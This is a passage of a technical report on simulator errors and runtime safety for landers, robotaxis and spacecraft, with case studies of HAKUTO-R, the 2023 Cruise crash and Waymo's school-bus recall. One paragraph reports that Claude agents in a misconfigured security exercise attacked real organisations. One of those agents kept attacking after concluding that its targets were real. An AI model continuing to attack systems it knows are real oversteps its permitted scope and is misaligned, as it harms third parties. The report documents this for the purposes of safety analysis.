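The lander began its descent from an altitude of about 100 kilometres. On the way to the landing site, it passed over a cliff about 3 kilometres high at the rim of a crater, and the measured altitude rose sharply. SpaceNews identifies the instrument as a laser rangefinder. According to the newsletter Moon Monday, the reading was correct because the ground had dropped away beneath the lander.

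The software compared the reading with its own altitude estimate and found a larger gap than its designers had expected. It classified the reading as a sensor fault and blocked the rangefinder's data from then on. ispace had included this filter to keep the lander stable if a sensor failed.

Without the rangefinder, the software's altitude estimate stayed wrong by about 5 kilometres. At the scheduled landing time, the lander was upright and descending at less than 1 metre per second, as planned for touchdown, but the surface was still 5 kilometres below. At that speed, the rest of the descent would have taken more than 80 minutes. The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and ispace believes it then fell to the surface.

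The filter detected a real conflict but resolved it incorrectly. ispace attributes this partly to a change of landing site after the critical design review in February 2021. The company ran many landing simulations, but they did not adequately include the terrain along the new route.

That omission affects how a designer would interpret a sudden jump in altitude. The relative odds of the two explanations are

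$$\frac{P(\text{fault}\mid\text{jump})}{P(\text{cliff}\mid\text{jump})} = \frac{P(\text{jump}\mid\text{fault})\,P(\text{fault})}{P(\text{jump}\mid\text{cliff})\,P(\text{cliff})},$$

where each $P$ is a probability and the vertical bar means "given". If no simulated route crosses a large cliff, $P(\text{cliff})$ seems to be close to zero, and even a rare sensor fault looks like the better explanation. On the route the lander flew, the cliff was certain. The gap in the simulations could therefore make a correct measurement look like a broken instrument.

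Other evidence might have distinguished the two explanations. A terrain map of the new route would have predicted the jump. After the lander passed the rim, a working rangefinder should have shown the altitude falling at the same rate as the lander descended, while a broken one would probably have stuck at one value or jumped about. Software that kept comparing the rejected readings with the lander's speed could have started using them again. When the estimated altitude reached zero without a touchdown, this second conflict suggested that the estimate was wrong.

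More sensors make it easier to find a faulty one. If two altimeters disagree, at least one is wrong. With three, the software can use the majority reading, unless two share a fault. But three working altimeters would all have detected the cliff, and a filter that gave its own estimate more weight than any measurement could have rejected all three readings.

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on computers, can also mistake real systems for a test. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), the AI company Anthropic describes security exercises in which the instructions told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the agents gained access to the systems of three real organisations. One model eventually recognised in all four of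 its runs that the target was real, but continued the attack each time. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. A second model considered that it might be on the real internet but decided that it was still in a simulation, partly because it took the system date of 2026 as a sign that the environment was staged. The third treated its targets as simulated for most of the run, then concluded that the system it had entered was real and stopped. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison of the models.

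## Halting safely when the model no longer fits

When a car measures half the braking its model predicted, it has to respond before anyone knows whether the road, the brakes or the sensor is at fault. Stopping is only one option. According to Or, runtime software can authorise a proposed action, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback, or escalate to a person. A fallback is a simpler, better-verified behaviour that takes over when the main controller is not trusted.

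A modification can be slight. Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, describe a filter for small spacecraft that fly around another one to inspect it. If the main controller wants the thrust $u_{\text{des}}$, the filter applies

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u \,\in\, \text{safe}} \|u_{\text{des}} - u\|^2,$$

which is the safe command closest to the one requested. A car could do the same by capping its speed and leaving the steering alone.

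More serious problems call for stronger responses. Cruise (2024), a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors, published its cars' scale of responses in an investigation report.

| Degraded state | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless malfunction | Keep driving until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Finish the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and return for repair |
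| 3 | Malfunction that puts the ability to drive at risk | Pull over, park and wait for a crew |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually on the backup system while steering clear of places such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

This scale ranks malfunctions. A car whose model uses the wrong friction value may have no malfunction, so it also needs a monitor that compares the model with actual road conditions.

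Handing control to a person takes time. If a remote operator needs five seconds to connect and understand the scene, a car moving at 10 metres per second travels 50 metres in that time. The car therefore has to reach a state in which it can wait safely before it requests help.

### The Simplex arrangement

Engineers often organise a fallback using the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, describe its three parts. The main controller performs the task and may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify. The safety controller is simple enough to verify. Switching logic decides which controller is in charge. They compare the design to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, in which the student may drive as long as the instructor can still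 intervene.

Leaving the safety controller in charge all the time would be safe, but the machine might do its job slowly or not at all. The difficulty is letting the main controller run for as long as possible while still switching to the safety controller in time.

Musau and colleagues built a version for a one-tenth-scale racing car.

1. The software takes the command that the main controller proposes.
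2. It computes the car's reachable set, meaning every state the car could get into over a short period, given the uncertainty in its sensors and model.
3. It computes a similar set for each opposing car, assuming that the opponent keeps its speed and direction.
4. If the car's set overlaps an obstacle or an opponent's set, the safety controller takes over.

The method checks only where the main controller's commands could lead, regardless of how the controller works. A reachable set also covers every case within the stated limits, not just those someone has simulated. But those limits are assumptions too. An opponent that swerves can leave its predicted set, and a road can have less friction than the lowest value in the calculation.

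Checking that the main controller's next command won't cause a collision isn't enough. The fallback must still be able to reach safety from wherever that command leaves the car. For a fallback that brakes in a straight line, the condition is

$$d \ge v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $d$ is the clear distance ahead, $\tau$ is the delay before the brakes act, and the last term is the braking distance used in earlier examples. If the next command would break this condition, the fallback has to take over now.

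### Why the margin must be pessimistic

Suppose the car can see 10 metres of clear road and its brakes respond after 0.2 seconds. The simulator used a friction coefficient of 0.8, but the car has evidence that the true value may be 0.4. The table shows the highest speed the switching condition allows under each assumption, and what happens at that speed if an obstacle appears 10 metres ahead and the true value is 0.4.

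| Assumed friction | Highest speed allowed | Result on the real road |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11.1 m/s | Hits the obstacle at 7.8 m/s |
| 0.6 | 9.7 m/s | Hits the obstacle at 5.6 m/s |
| 0.4 | 8.1 m/s | Stops just in time |

The simulated friction would have let the car travel at 10 metres per second, but it would then need 14.7 metres to stop on the real road. Averaging the two friction values doesn't help much, because the road has one friction value and the average may be too high to be safe. If the software assumes a friction of 0.4 and the road turns out to be dry, driving at 8.1 instead of 10 metres per second adds 23 seconds per kilometre.

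Or's conservative rule from the previous section can be written as a limit on the worst case:

$$q(a) = \max_{s\,\in\,\mathcal{U}}\;\max_{k}\;c_k(a,s).$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of possible states, and $c_k(a,s)$ is positive if action $a$ would break safety rule $k$ in state $s$. The software allows the action only if $q(a)$ is zero or less. In the braking example, both friction values belong in $\mathcal{U}$ until someone can rule one out.

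The timing matters as much as the margin. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and detects the low friction only when it brakes for the obstacle, with 8 metres left once the brakes act. The monitor may raise a correct alarm a tenth of a second later, but the car is already braking as hard as the road allows, and it hits the obstacle at 6.1 metres per second. To slow to 8.1 metres per second in time by braking gently at 2 m/s², it would have needed to start about 9 metres earlier.

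Gentle braking doesn't reveal how much grip is left (see the previous section), so the car has to lower its friction estimate on weaker evidence, such as rain, near-freezing temperatures or a slipping wheel.

Dunlap and colleagues build the same kind of pessimism into their spacecraft. Each has a mass of 12 kilograms and a maximum thrust of 1 newton along each axis, which gives an acceleration of 0.083 m/s². Orbital motion can work against the thrusters, so the safety rule subtracts its worst-case effect:

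$$a_{\text{max}} = \frac{u_{\text{max}}}{m} - 3n^2 r - 2nv_{\text{max}},$$

where $u_{\text{max}}$ is the maximum thrust, $m$ is the mass, $n$ is the orbital rate in radians per second, $r$ is the distance from the inspected craft and $v_{\text{max}}$ is the speed limit along each axis. At the maximum permitted distance of 1,000 metres, this leaves 0.078 m/s². The filter therefore starts braking slightly earlier than it would if it counted on full thrust.

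Whether a value is pessimistic depends on the hazard. When the HAKUTO-R lander's rangefinder and altitude estimate disagreed by 5 kilometres, trusting the lower altitude was the cautious way to avoid a hard landing, but it risked using up the fuel because the lander slowed for a surface that was still far below. A designer has to check each plausible altitude against both hazards, and sometimes no single action is safe at all of those altitudes.

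### When stopping does harm

A drone that cuts its motors 30 metres up hits the ground at about 24 metres per second, ignoring air resistance. Hovering only delays the landing and drains the battery. The drone has to start landing while it has enough charge to finish, so the condition for switching to the fallback must account for energy as well as distance. The fallback also shouldn't rely on the disputed evidence. For example, if the drone's satellite position may be wrong, flying back to its launch point automatically could take it into a building.

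A robot arm holding a heavy casting may drop it if the emergency stop cuts power to the gripper. Freezing in place avoids that, but if the arm has pinned someone's hand, freezing keeps the hand trapped. *Physical AI* notes that a failed action can leave a robot unable to continue its original plan, so designers need to provide for recovery, safe termination or human help.

A car that stops in a live lane can cause a crash behind it. Suppose a driver comes round a bend at 25 metres per second and sees the stopped car 60 metres ahead. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the driver needs 82 metres to stop and hits the car at about 18 metres per second. It would have been safer for the stopped car to slow down and leave the road, if it could still steer and sense its surroundings.

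An automated vehicle that cannot continue tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) points out that the remaining risk need not be minimal, and that SAE J3016, the industry document that defines the term, explicitly excludes safety from its scope.

An orbiting spacecraft keeps moving when its thrusters are off, so Dunlap and colleagues require each one to stay on a path that would miss the others for the next 500 seconds even if it lost all thrust. They leave the fuel limit out of the rules this filter enforces, because avoiding a collision takes fuel and a strict limit could prevent the filter from acting.

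### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but hit and ran over her. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car came to a complete stop and then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath. It travelled about 20 feet (6 metres) before its final stop.

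The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash for Cruise, which published a redacted version of the review. The times below start when the car's bumper touched the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (8.3 m/s), and its software wrongly records a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car moves off to pull over, and later reaches 7.7 mph (3.4 m/s) |
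| 3.8 s | Traction control activates because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation puts the car into a degraded state, and it begins to stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest |

The software estimated the location of the impact from the positions of objects it had tracked just beforehand. The lidar sensors that supplied these positions could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

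Because the software treated a side impact as less severe than a frontal one, that error led the car to try to stop in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software didn't accept the position as a stopping place. Exponent calls the misjudged collision the root cause of the later movement and the map error a contributing factor. Correcting either error would probably have kept the car still.

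Exponent found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the incident, but that does not show the design was adequate. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

The car acted on one interpretation of a collision when a worse one was possible, which makes the case relevant here even though the findings don't depend on a simulator error. If software can't rule out a person under the car, the pessimistic choice after a collision is to stay put, unless staying is more dangerous. Exponent concludes that an alert human driver would have known about the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

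The wheel-speed check limited the harm, even though the software never identified what was wrong. Koopman, citing the investigation report, says the car might otherwise have dragged the pedestrian for up to 100 feet (30 metres). Koopman and Exponent differ on whether the car could have avoided the initial collision, but both fault it for moving again.

### Fallbacks that share the simulator's errors

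A fallback offers little protection if engineers have tested it only in the simulator whose errors caused the main controller to fail. Suppose they test emergency braking with a friction coefficient of 0.8. The simulated car stops from 10 metres per second in 8.4 metres every time, so they set the fallback to take over when 9 metres remain. But the real road is wet, and the car needs 14.7 metres to stop. More simulated runs with the same friction coefficient would not reveal the error.

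Shared errors also undermine calculations that multiply failure rates. Suppose the main controller gets into trouble on one drive in 1,000, and the fallback fails in one of every 1,000 simulated emergencies. Multiplying these gives one crash in a million drives. Now suppose that one drive in 100 is on a road more slippery than any in the simulator, and that the fallback always fails on such roads. The crash rate is then about one in 91,000 drives, 11 times the estimate. It would be higher still if the main controller also got into trouble more often on slippery roads.

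Physical testing is more practical for the fallback because it is simple. Testing its braking from five speeds on four surfaces, five times each, takes 100 track runs. Testing everything the main controller might do would take far more. The 100 runs could expose a wrong friction value or a missing brake delay, though they wouldn't prove that the fallback works everywhere.

Musau and colleagues tested their arrangement both in simulation and on a physical model car. Dunlap and colleagues used only simulation. In their random trials, one central filter always kept all the spacecraft safe, but separate filters on each craft sometimes failed. A fallback that works for one machine may therefore need further testing when several machines have to avoid one another.

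### A 2026 test of runtime assurance

Runtime assurance means monitoring a controller during operation and intervening to keep the system safe. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested whether runtime assurance could also keep a simulated car on its mission. The car had to pass checkpoints, avoid restricted zones and reach a goal before its fuel budget ran out. They corrupted the car's high-level commands so that it could fail its mission without hitting anything, for example by skipping a checkpoint.

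Their monitor predicts several steps ahead. If a command would lead to unsafe driving or make the mission impossible, the monitor replaces it with cautious lane-following at reduced speed. The table compares the monitor with three alternatives over 108 runs each.

| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Fallback activations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Checks the mission's current state | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
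| Simplex, checking only driving safety | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Predicts driving safety and mission progress | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The margins of error are 8 to 9 percentage points, so the improvement to 73% is unlikely to be chance. The current-state monitor detected many faults and activated the fallback about 30 times per run, but it often intervened too late, so it didn't complete any more missions. The new monitor completed 52% of missions when it predicted one step ahead and 72% with four steps, but only 73% with eight.

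Tsai and Hariri also tried the monitor with a neural network that chose lanes and speeds. Over 36 runs, the share of missions completed rose from 28% to 75%.

They then examined 30 runs in which the mission failed despite their monitor. The fallback activated in all 30 but was not enough. Twenty-four runs involved a driving safety failure, and 21 took place in dense traffic. The researchers mainly blame the weak fallback, although detection was late or absent in nine runs. Many of these failures would probably still occur if only the monitor were improved.

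The result supports looking ahead, but it doesn't show how well runtime assurance handles a reality gap. The experiment ran entirely in simulation, and the faults were in the commands, not in the model of the road. The mission faults were also kinds that the new monitor checks for, which put the Simplex version at a disadvantage.

### The cost of needless halts

In runs without faults, Tsai and Hariri's monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. The differences between settings may be noise, since the reported averages are all consistent with six runs per setting. Even a low rate of false rejections can matter on the road. Koopman describes tension between Cruise and San Francisco before the collision, especially over incidents in which Cruise's cars interfered with emergency responders or added to congestion.

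A simple calculation shows when a milder response is better. Let $p$ be the probability that an alarm is genuine, and suppose that ignoring a genuine alarm causes 100 units of harm on average. Stopping prevents that harm but causes 5 units of its own. Slowing down causes 0.5 units and leaves a fifth of the original harm. The expected harm is then

- $100p$ for continuing,
- $0.5 + 20p$ for slowing down,
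- $5$ for stopping.

With these made-up figures, the car should continue if $p$ is below about 0.6%, slow down if it is between 0.6% and 22.5%, and stop if it is higher. Just after a blind bend, stopping might cause 20 units of harm instead of 5. The car should then slow down and look for a safer place to stop, unless it is at least 97.5% sure that the alarm is genuine.

### Who may authorise a restart

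Once a car has stopped, the alarm may clear even though nobody has fixed the problem. A stationary car isn't braking, so it no longer measures a shortfall in braking. If the software resumes driving whenever the alarm clears, it could take the car back into the same danger. Engineers can prevent this by latching the alarm, so that it stays on until an authorized person clears it.

Cruise's rules already required a field team to retrieve any car with a serious malfunction (degraded state 3 or above), and the car received no new trips. But after the collision, the car started moving again on its own within a twentieth of a second. Koopman argues that it should have needed at least an override from remote staff before moving, because its recent data indicated that it had probably struck a pedestrian and then lost track of her.

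Remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. A rule that kept the car still until they responded would have given them a chance to intervene. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one operator saw the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and said that the bumps were audible. Koopman notes that the remote team seems to have known about the dragging almost immediately, while the company's crisis team had to work it out early the next morning. Anyone with the authority to keep a car or a fleet stopped needs that information quickly.

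The decision to resume service eventually passed to the regulator. On 24 October 2023, California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and test without drivers. The order barred commercial operations until Cruise showed the department that it had corrected the deficiencies. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave no end date because such suspensions have no set length.

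A regulator in this position depends on the company for much of its evidence. The California DMV said that the video Cruise showed it on 3 October ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the later movement from another agency. It received the additional footage on 13 October. Cruise's outside lawyers concluded that staff had played or tried to play the full video in their meetings with regulators, but connection problems had probably kept some regulators from seeing it properly. Staff had not pointed out the dragging to the DMV because they expected the DMV to see it in the video.

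## Finding the cause, repairing the evidence and deciding to resume

Once a machine has stopped, engineers have time for reconciliation, which means finding out which evidence was wrong, correcting it, and re-examining every conclusion that relied on it. The table sets out a procedure for this. Some of the steps come from published practice. The other steps, and the order, are this report's synthesis of the cases in earlier sections.

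| Step | What engineers do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve | Copy the logs and record the version of every component | Published: US investigators request these records |
| 2. Check the measurement | Test the sensors and the test set-up | Published: Fremont and colleagues corrected for staging errors. Doing it before changing the simulator is synthesis |
| 3. Replay | Rebuild the event in simulation from its log | Published: *Sim2Val*, Zhou and colleagues |
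| 4. Isolate | Change one suspected factor at a time | Published: Zhou and colleagues, Lambertenghi and colleagues |
| 5. Classify | Decide what kind of error it was | Synthesis |
| 6. Repair and predict | Correct the error, then predict new physical tests | Published: ordinary validation practice |
| 7. Reopen | Re-examine earlier results that relied on the error | Synthesis |
| 8. Decide | Resume, resume within limits, or stay stopped | Synthesis |

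### Preserving and checking the record

Engineers should first copy the robot's software and logs, because the software may update overnight and the logs may be overwritten. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about its cars' behaviour around school buses, is a useful guide to what to keep. NHTSA asked for the exact software and hardware version at each incident and for video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until 30 seconds after it. It also asked for the car's planned path and its predictions of other road users' movements, synchronised with the video. Without those predictions, an investigator could see that a car drove on but might not be able to tell why. Engineers should also save the simulator's version, settings and random seeds, or they may be unable to repeat the simulation.

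Next, they check the physical measurement against an independent one. In the first section's example of a faulty speed sensor, a second speed measurement would have shown that the simulator was right and did not need adjusting.

### Replaying the event

Log replay means rebuilding a recorded event in simulation and running the software through it again. Engineers can use it to narrow down where an error lies by making three comparisons.

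1. Feed the recorded sensor data to the same version of the driving software. If its commands differ from those in the log, the cause may be a different setting, or timing on the car's own computer.
2. Feed the recorded commands to the simulated car. If it moves differently from the real one, the error is in the simulated vehicle or road.
3. Put the simulated car where the real one was and compare the sensor readings. Differences point to the sensor models.

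In the earlier example, a car travels at 10 metres per second towards an obstacle 13.5 metres away. The simulated car stops after 6.4 metres, but the real one needs 14.7 metres and hits the obstacle. In replay, the software issues the same brake command as on the road, which makes a software mismatch unlikely. Given that command, the simulated car again stops after 6.4 metres, so the fault lies in the simulated vehicle or road. The real car's recorded deceleration begins 0.2 seconds after the command and levels off at 3.9 m/s² instead of the simulated 7.8, which suggests both a brake delay and low friction.

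Fremont and colleagues found that some driving software behaves slightly differently each time it receives identical inputs, so a single replay can mislead. Replay is also less reliable for testing a fix that changes how the car moves, because recorded drivers can't react to the change. A parked truck doesn't pose this problem because it stays where it is whatever the car does.

### Changing one factor at a time

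Zhou and colleagues traced failures to a physics engine this way, and Lambertenghi and colleagues traced a model car's failures to its perception.

The same approach can also rule out a suspected cause. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* considers whether simulators ranked policies differently only because their simulated objects differed. In the task with the worst-matched objects, putting a banana in a box, the researchers replaced the banana with corn, a zucchini, a hot dog, a carrot and a cucumber in turn. The policies kept the same ranking even though their success rates changed. The mismatch in objects therefore probably didn't cause the different rankings, although the researchers tested this on only one task in one simulator.

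Changing one factor at a time can miss the cause when two errors act together. In the braking example, the simulated car still stops in time if engineers correct only the friction or only the delay, so an engineer who checked only whether the car stopped in time would wrongly rule out both errors.

Comparing distances avoids this mistake, because each correction moves the result towards the real 14.7 metres. Engineers can also try every combination of corrections, which takes only 32 simulated runs for five suspected causes.

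### Classifying the cause

The kind of error determines the repair.

| Cause | Typical evidence | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | An independent sensor contradicts the first one | Fix the sensor and refit anything that used its data |
| Wrong parameter | One new value brings many different tests into line | Fit the parameter again |
| Wrong model structure | The best value changes from test to test | Add the missing mechanism or model the remaining error |
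| Missing scenario | The simulator gives the right result once someone adds the situation | Add the situation and variations on it |
| Software mismatch | The deployed version or its settings differ from those in the simulated test | Repeat the simulated tests with the deployed software |

An event can have several causes. The braking example has a wrong parameter (friction) and a missing mechanism (the delay).

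### When the event cannot be reproduced

Suppose engineers replay a failure 20 times and it never recurs. They can't conclude that it was a fluke, because a failure that recurs in 10% of replays would still produce 20 clean ones about 12% of the time. The log may also lack whatever caused the failure, such as a patch of oil. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that nobody can reproduce chaotic phenomena such as turbulence exactly, even with a perfect model.

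The physical failure still counts. One failure in 50 runs puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 9.1%, and deleting it as unexplained would lower the bound to 5.8% without making the machine any safer. The engineers should record the cause as unknown and stop relying on the simulator in similar conditions. They can also add sensors that would separate the remaining explanations, repeat the physical test as closely as possible, and keep the machine out of those conditions in the meantime. (This advice is synthesis too.)

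### Fitting parameters to measurements

System identification chooses the parameter values that make the simulator match physical measurements. In its simplest form, engineers minimise the squared error,

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i}\big(y_i-\eta(x_i,\theta)\big)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the measurement in test $i$, $x_i$ describes the test conditions, such as speed, and $\eta(x_i,\theta)$ is the simulator's output with parameters $\theta$.

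This works well if the simulator includes the right mechanisms and the tests vary enough to separate their effects. If the simulator lacks a mechanism, the fitted parameters compensate for it and end up wrong. Suppose the engineers overlook the brake delay and fit friction to the collision at 10 metres per second. A friction coefficient of about 0.35 reproduces the stopping distance exactly, though the true value is 0.4.

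| Speed | Real stopping distance | Fitted simulator | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 4.2 m | 3.7 m | −0.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 14.7 m | 14.7 m | 0 |
| 20 m/s | 55.0 m | 59.0 m | +4.0 m |

At 5 metres per second, the fitted simulator shows the car stopping half a metre sooner than it really would, which creates false confidence in its braking. At 20 metres per second, the simulator would cause spurious failures.

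A good fit can also go out of date as the machine wears, and it may be wrong for another robot of the same design.

### Modelling the simulator's remaining error

Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed a more careful method in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001). In a simplified form, they write each observation as

$$y_i = \eta(x_i,\theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i.$$

The first term is the simulator's output. The discrepancy $\delta(x)$ is the error that would remain even with the right parameters, and $\varepsilon_i$ is measurement noise. Engineers state in advance which parameter values and discrepancies are plausible, then use Bayes' rule to update those judgments with the measurements. They usually model the discrepancy as a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown smooth curve. The predictions then include uncertainty about the simulator's error, which ordinary fitting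 leaves out.

Parameter error and model error can be indistinguishable. In the example, the real car stops from speed $v$ in $0.2v + 0.127v^2$ metres, and two explanations fit this distance at every speed.

- Friction is 0.4, so the simulator gives $0.127v^2$, and the discrepancy is $0.2v$.
- Friction is 0.35, so the simulator gives $0.147v^2$, and the discrepancy is $0.2v - 0.02v^2$.

More stopping tests on the same road can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same stopping distance at every speed. Choosing between them requires knowledge from outside these tests. For example, a mechanic could measure the brake delay directly, or an engineer could argue that an error caused by a delay should grow in proportion to speed.

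Both explanations give the same predictions for the same wet road. But if the engineers then set friction to 0.8 for a dry road and keep the discrepancy, the predictions differ. At 10 metres per second, the first explanation gives the correct 8.4 metres, while the second gives 6.4 because its discrepancy is zero at that speed. A calibrated simulator that predicts well within the tested conditions can therefore still predict badly outside them.

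### Learned residual models

A learned residual model corrects the simulator at every time step. Engineers train a small neural network $r_\phi$ on the differences between real and simulated motion and add its output to the simulator's prediction:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}(s_t,a_t) + r_\phi(s_t,a_t),$$

where $f_{\text{sim}}(s_t,a_t)$ is the state that the simulator predicts after action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The engineers don't need to know which mechanism is missing. This is convenient for things like play in a gearbox, which are hard to write down as equations.

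The network can correct only the simulator errors that appear in its training data. If all the recordings show gentle braking, which a wet road allows as easily as a dry one, the simulator already matches them and the network learns a correction of about zero. It will make no correction in an emergency stop, when the wet road does affect braking. The network may also learn a faulty sensor's error as if it were physics. A policy trained in the corrected simulator can exploit the network's mistakes as readily as it can exploit the physics engine's.

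A team also can't reuse its training pairs to estimate performance, which limited the benefit of *Sim2Val*'s learned correction for a four-legged robot.

### Making the policy tolerant

Domain randomisation leaves the simulator's error in place and trains the policy to cope with it. The simulator draws physical properties $\xi$, such as friction and mass, at random from a distribution $p(\xi)$, and training looks for the policy with the best average performance:

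$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big].$$

Randomising the wrong properties may not help. The six-legged robot that Hu and colleagues studied could not walk forward without falling until its training also varied static friction. Randomising a property over too wide a range may make the policy needlessly cautious, so that a car, for example, drives on dry roads as if they were wet.

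A tolerant policy doesn't make the simulator a better source of evidence. Suppose the simulator samples friction uniformly between 0.3 and 0.9, and the policy passes a braking test whenever friction is at least 0.4, giving a simulated pass rate of about 83%. The policy fails every time on a real road with friction of 0.35 and passes every time on one with 0.5, so the 83% doesn't predict its pass rate on either road.

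Fine-tuning a policy on simulated demonstrations before testing it, as in *A Practical Recipe*, also leaves the simulator unchanged. In the 2026 experiments, fine-tuning halved the average severity of the simulator's ranking mistakes (MMRV), from 0.030 to 0.015. The average error in the policies' pattern of weaknesses, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.110 to 0.041. These are large improvements for comparing policies, but they don't establish that any particular simulated success rate is right.

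### Predicting tests that played no part in the repair

Reproducing the original failure is weak evidence that a repair is correct. The engineers in the braking example had one adjustable parameter and one measurement, so they could have matched almost any stopping distance. The fit would have looked just as good if the real cause had been worn brakes.

A repaired simulator has to predict the results of physical tests that engineers didn't use to repair it. They should write down the predictions and their uncertainty before running the tests, and choose conditions in which rival explanations predict clearly different results. At 12 metres per second, low friction alone predicts a stop in 21.2 metres and friction plus a delay predicts 20.7, a difference that ordinary variation between runs could hide. At 20 metres per second, the predictions are 59 and 55 metres, so a few test stops should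 be enough to distinguish the explanations.

If the new predictions fail, the engineers can use those tests to improve the simulator again, but they then need further tests to validate it.

A repair can also break something that used to work, as Zhou and colleagues found with their cruder fix for false contacts. Engineers therefore need to repeat the tests the old simulator got right as well as those it got wrong.

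### Reopening earlier passes

A wrong assumption usually affects more tests than the one that exposed it. Suppose a team has run 10,000 simulated tests in which a car brakes from 10 metres per second on a wet road, with obstacles spread evenly between 10 and 40 metres away. The simulation used the wrong friction and left out the brake delay, so the car stopped after 6.4 metres and passed every test. With both errors corrected, the car needs 14.7 metres to stop and fails about 1,600 of the tests.

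To find such results, the team needs a record that links each one to the simulator version and assumptions behind it. The team can start with the tests passed by the smallest margins, since those results are the most likely to change. It should then look at what was based on the results, including the distance at which the fallback takes over, the monitor's alarm threshold and any claim in the safety case. A policy trained in the faulty simulator needs new tests and may need retraining.

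The team should also recheck old simulation failures. If the simulator made a task too hard, the team may have rejected a good policy or made the machine slower than necessary.

A change to the machine or its task can have the same effect as an error in the simulator. After ispace changed its lunar landing site, for example, revisiting the earlier simulations might have revealed the cliff that the lander's software later mishandled.

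### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a team has repaired the machine and wants physical evidence that it fails in fewer than 1% of runs. Kalra and Paddock's formula for miles without a fatality also works for independent runs without a failure. For 95% confidence, the team needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

or 299 runs. A handy approximation is that $n$ clean runs put the failure rate below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence.

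| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

At the pace of Fremont and colleagues' track tests, 300 runs would take about six days. The team has to decide beforehand how many failures to allow, because extending the test after each failure weakens the guarantee.

The runs must also be independent and reflect the conditions in which the machine will work. Three hundred stops on one wet track in one afternoon provide little evidence about stopping on other roads. If the team changes the software after a failure, the count restarts at zero.

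Retesting after each attempted fix makes it more likely that a machine will pass by luck. A machine that fails 1% of the time will still complete 300 clean runs about 5% of the time. If a team makes ten changes that don't lower that failure rate and tests each one with 300 runs, it has about a 40% chance of at least one clean batch. Whoever decides whether to resume should therefore see the failed batches as well.

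A 1% limit may be fine for a robot that occasionally drops a plastic part but far too lax for a car's emergency braking. The team may also be able to resume some operations before others. If the simulator was wrong only about wet roads, a car could return to work on dry ones, provided it can reliably tell when the road is wet and has somewhere safe to go if it starts raining.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

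Waymo's December 2025 recall is a public example of a repair that later road evidence called into question. Drivers in the US generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing red lights and extending a stop sign while children get on or off. The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes Waymo cars that slowed or stopped for a bus and then set off again too early. It doesn't mention what Waymo's simulations had predicted, so the case is evidence about validating a repair, not about a known simulator error.

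The cause was an interaction between old and new software. Waymo's cars already had a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus, and the older feature made the car drive on. Any earlier tests of that feature had used the old predictions, so they could not show how it would behave with the new ones.

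Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such incidents, and a company safety committee approved a fix on 30 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports had prompted the agency to open its own investigation on 17 October. Waymo installed the fix in stages from 5 to 17 November and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It linked 12 citations to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

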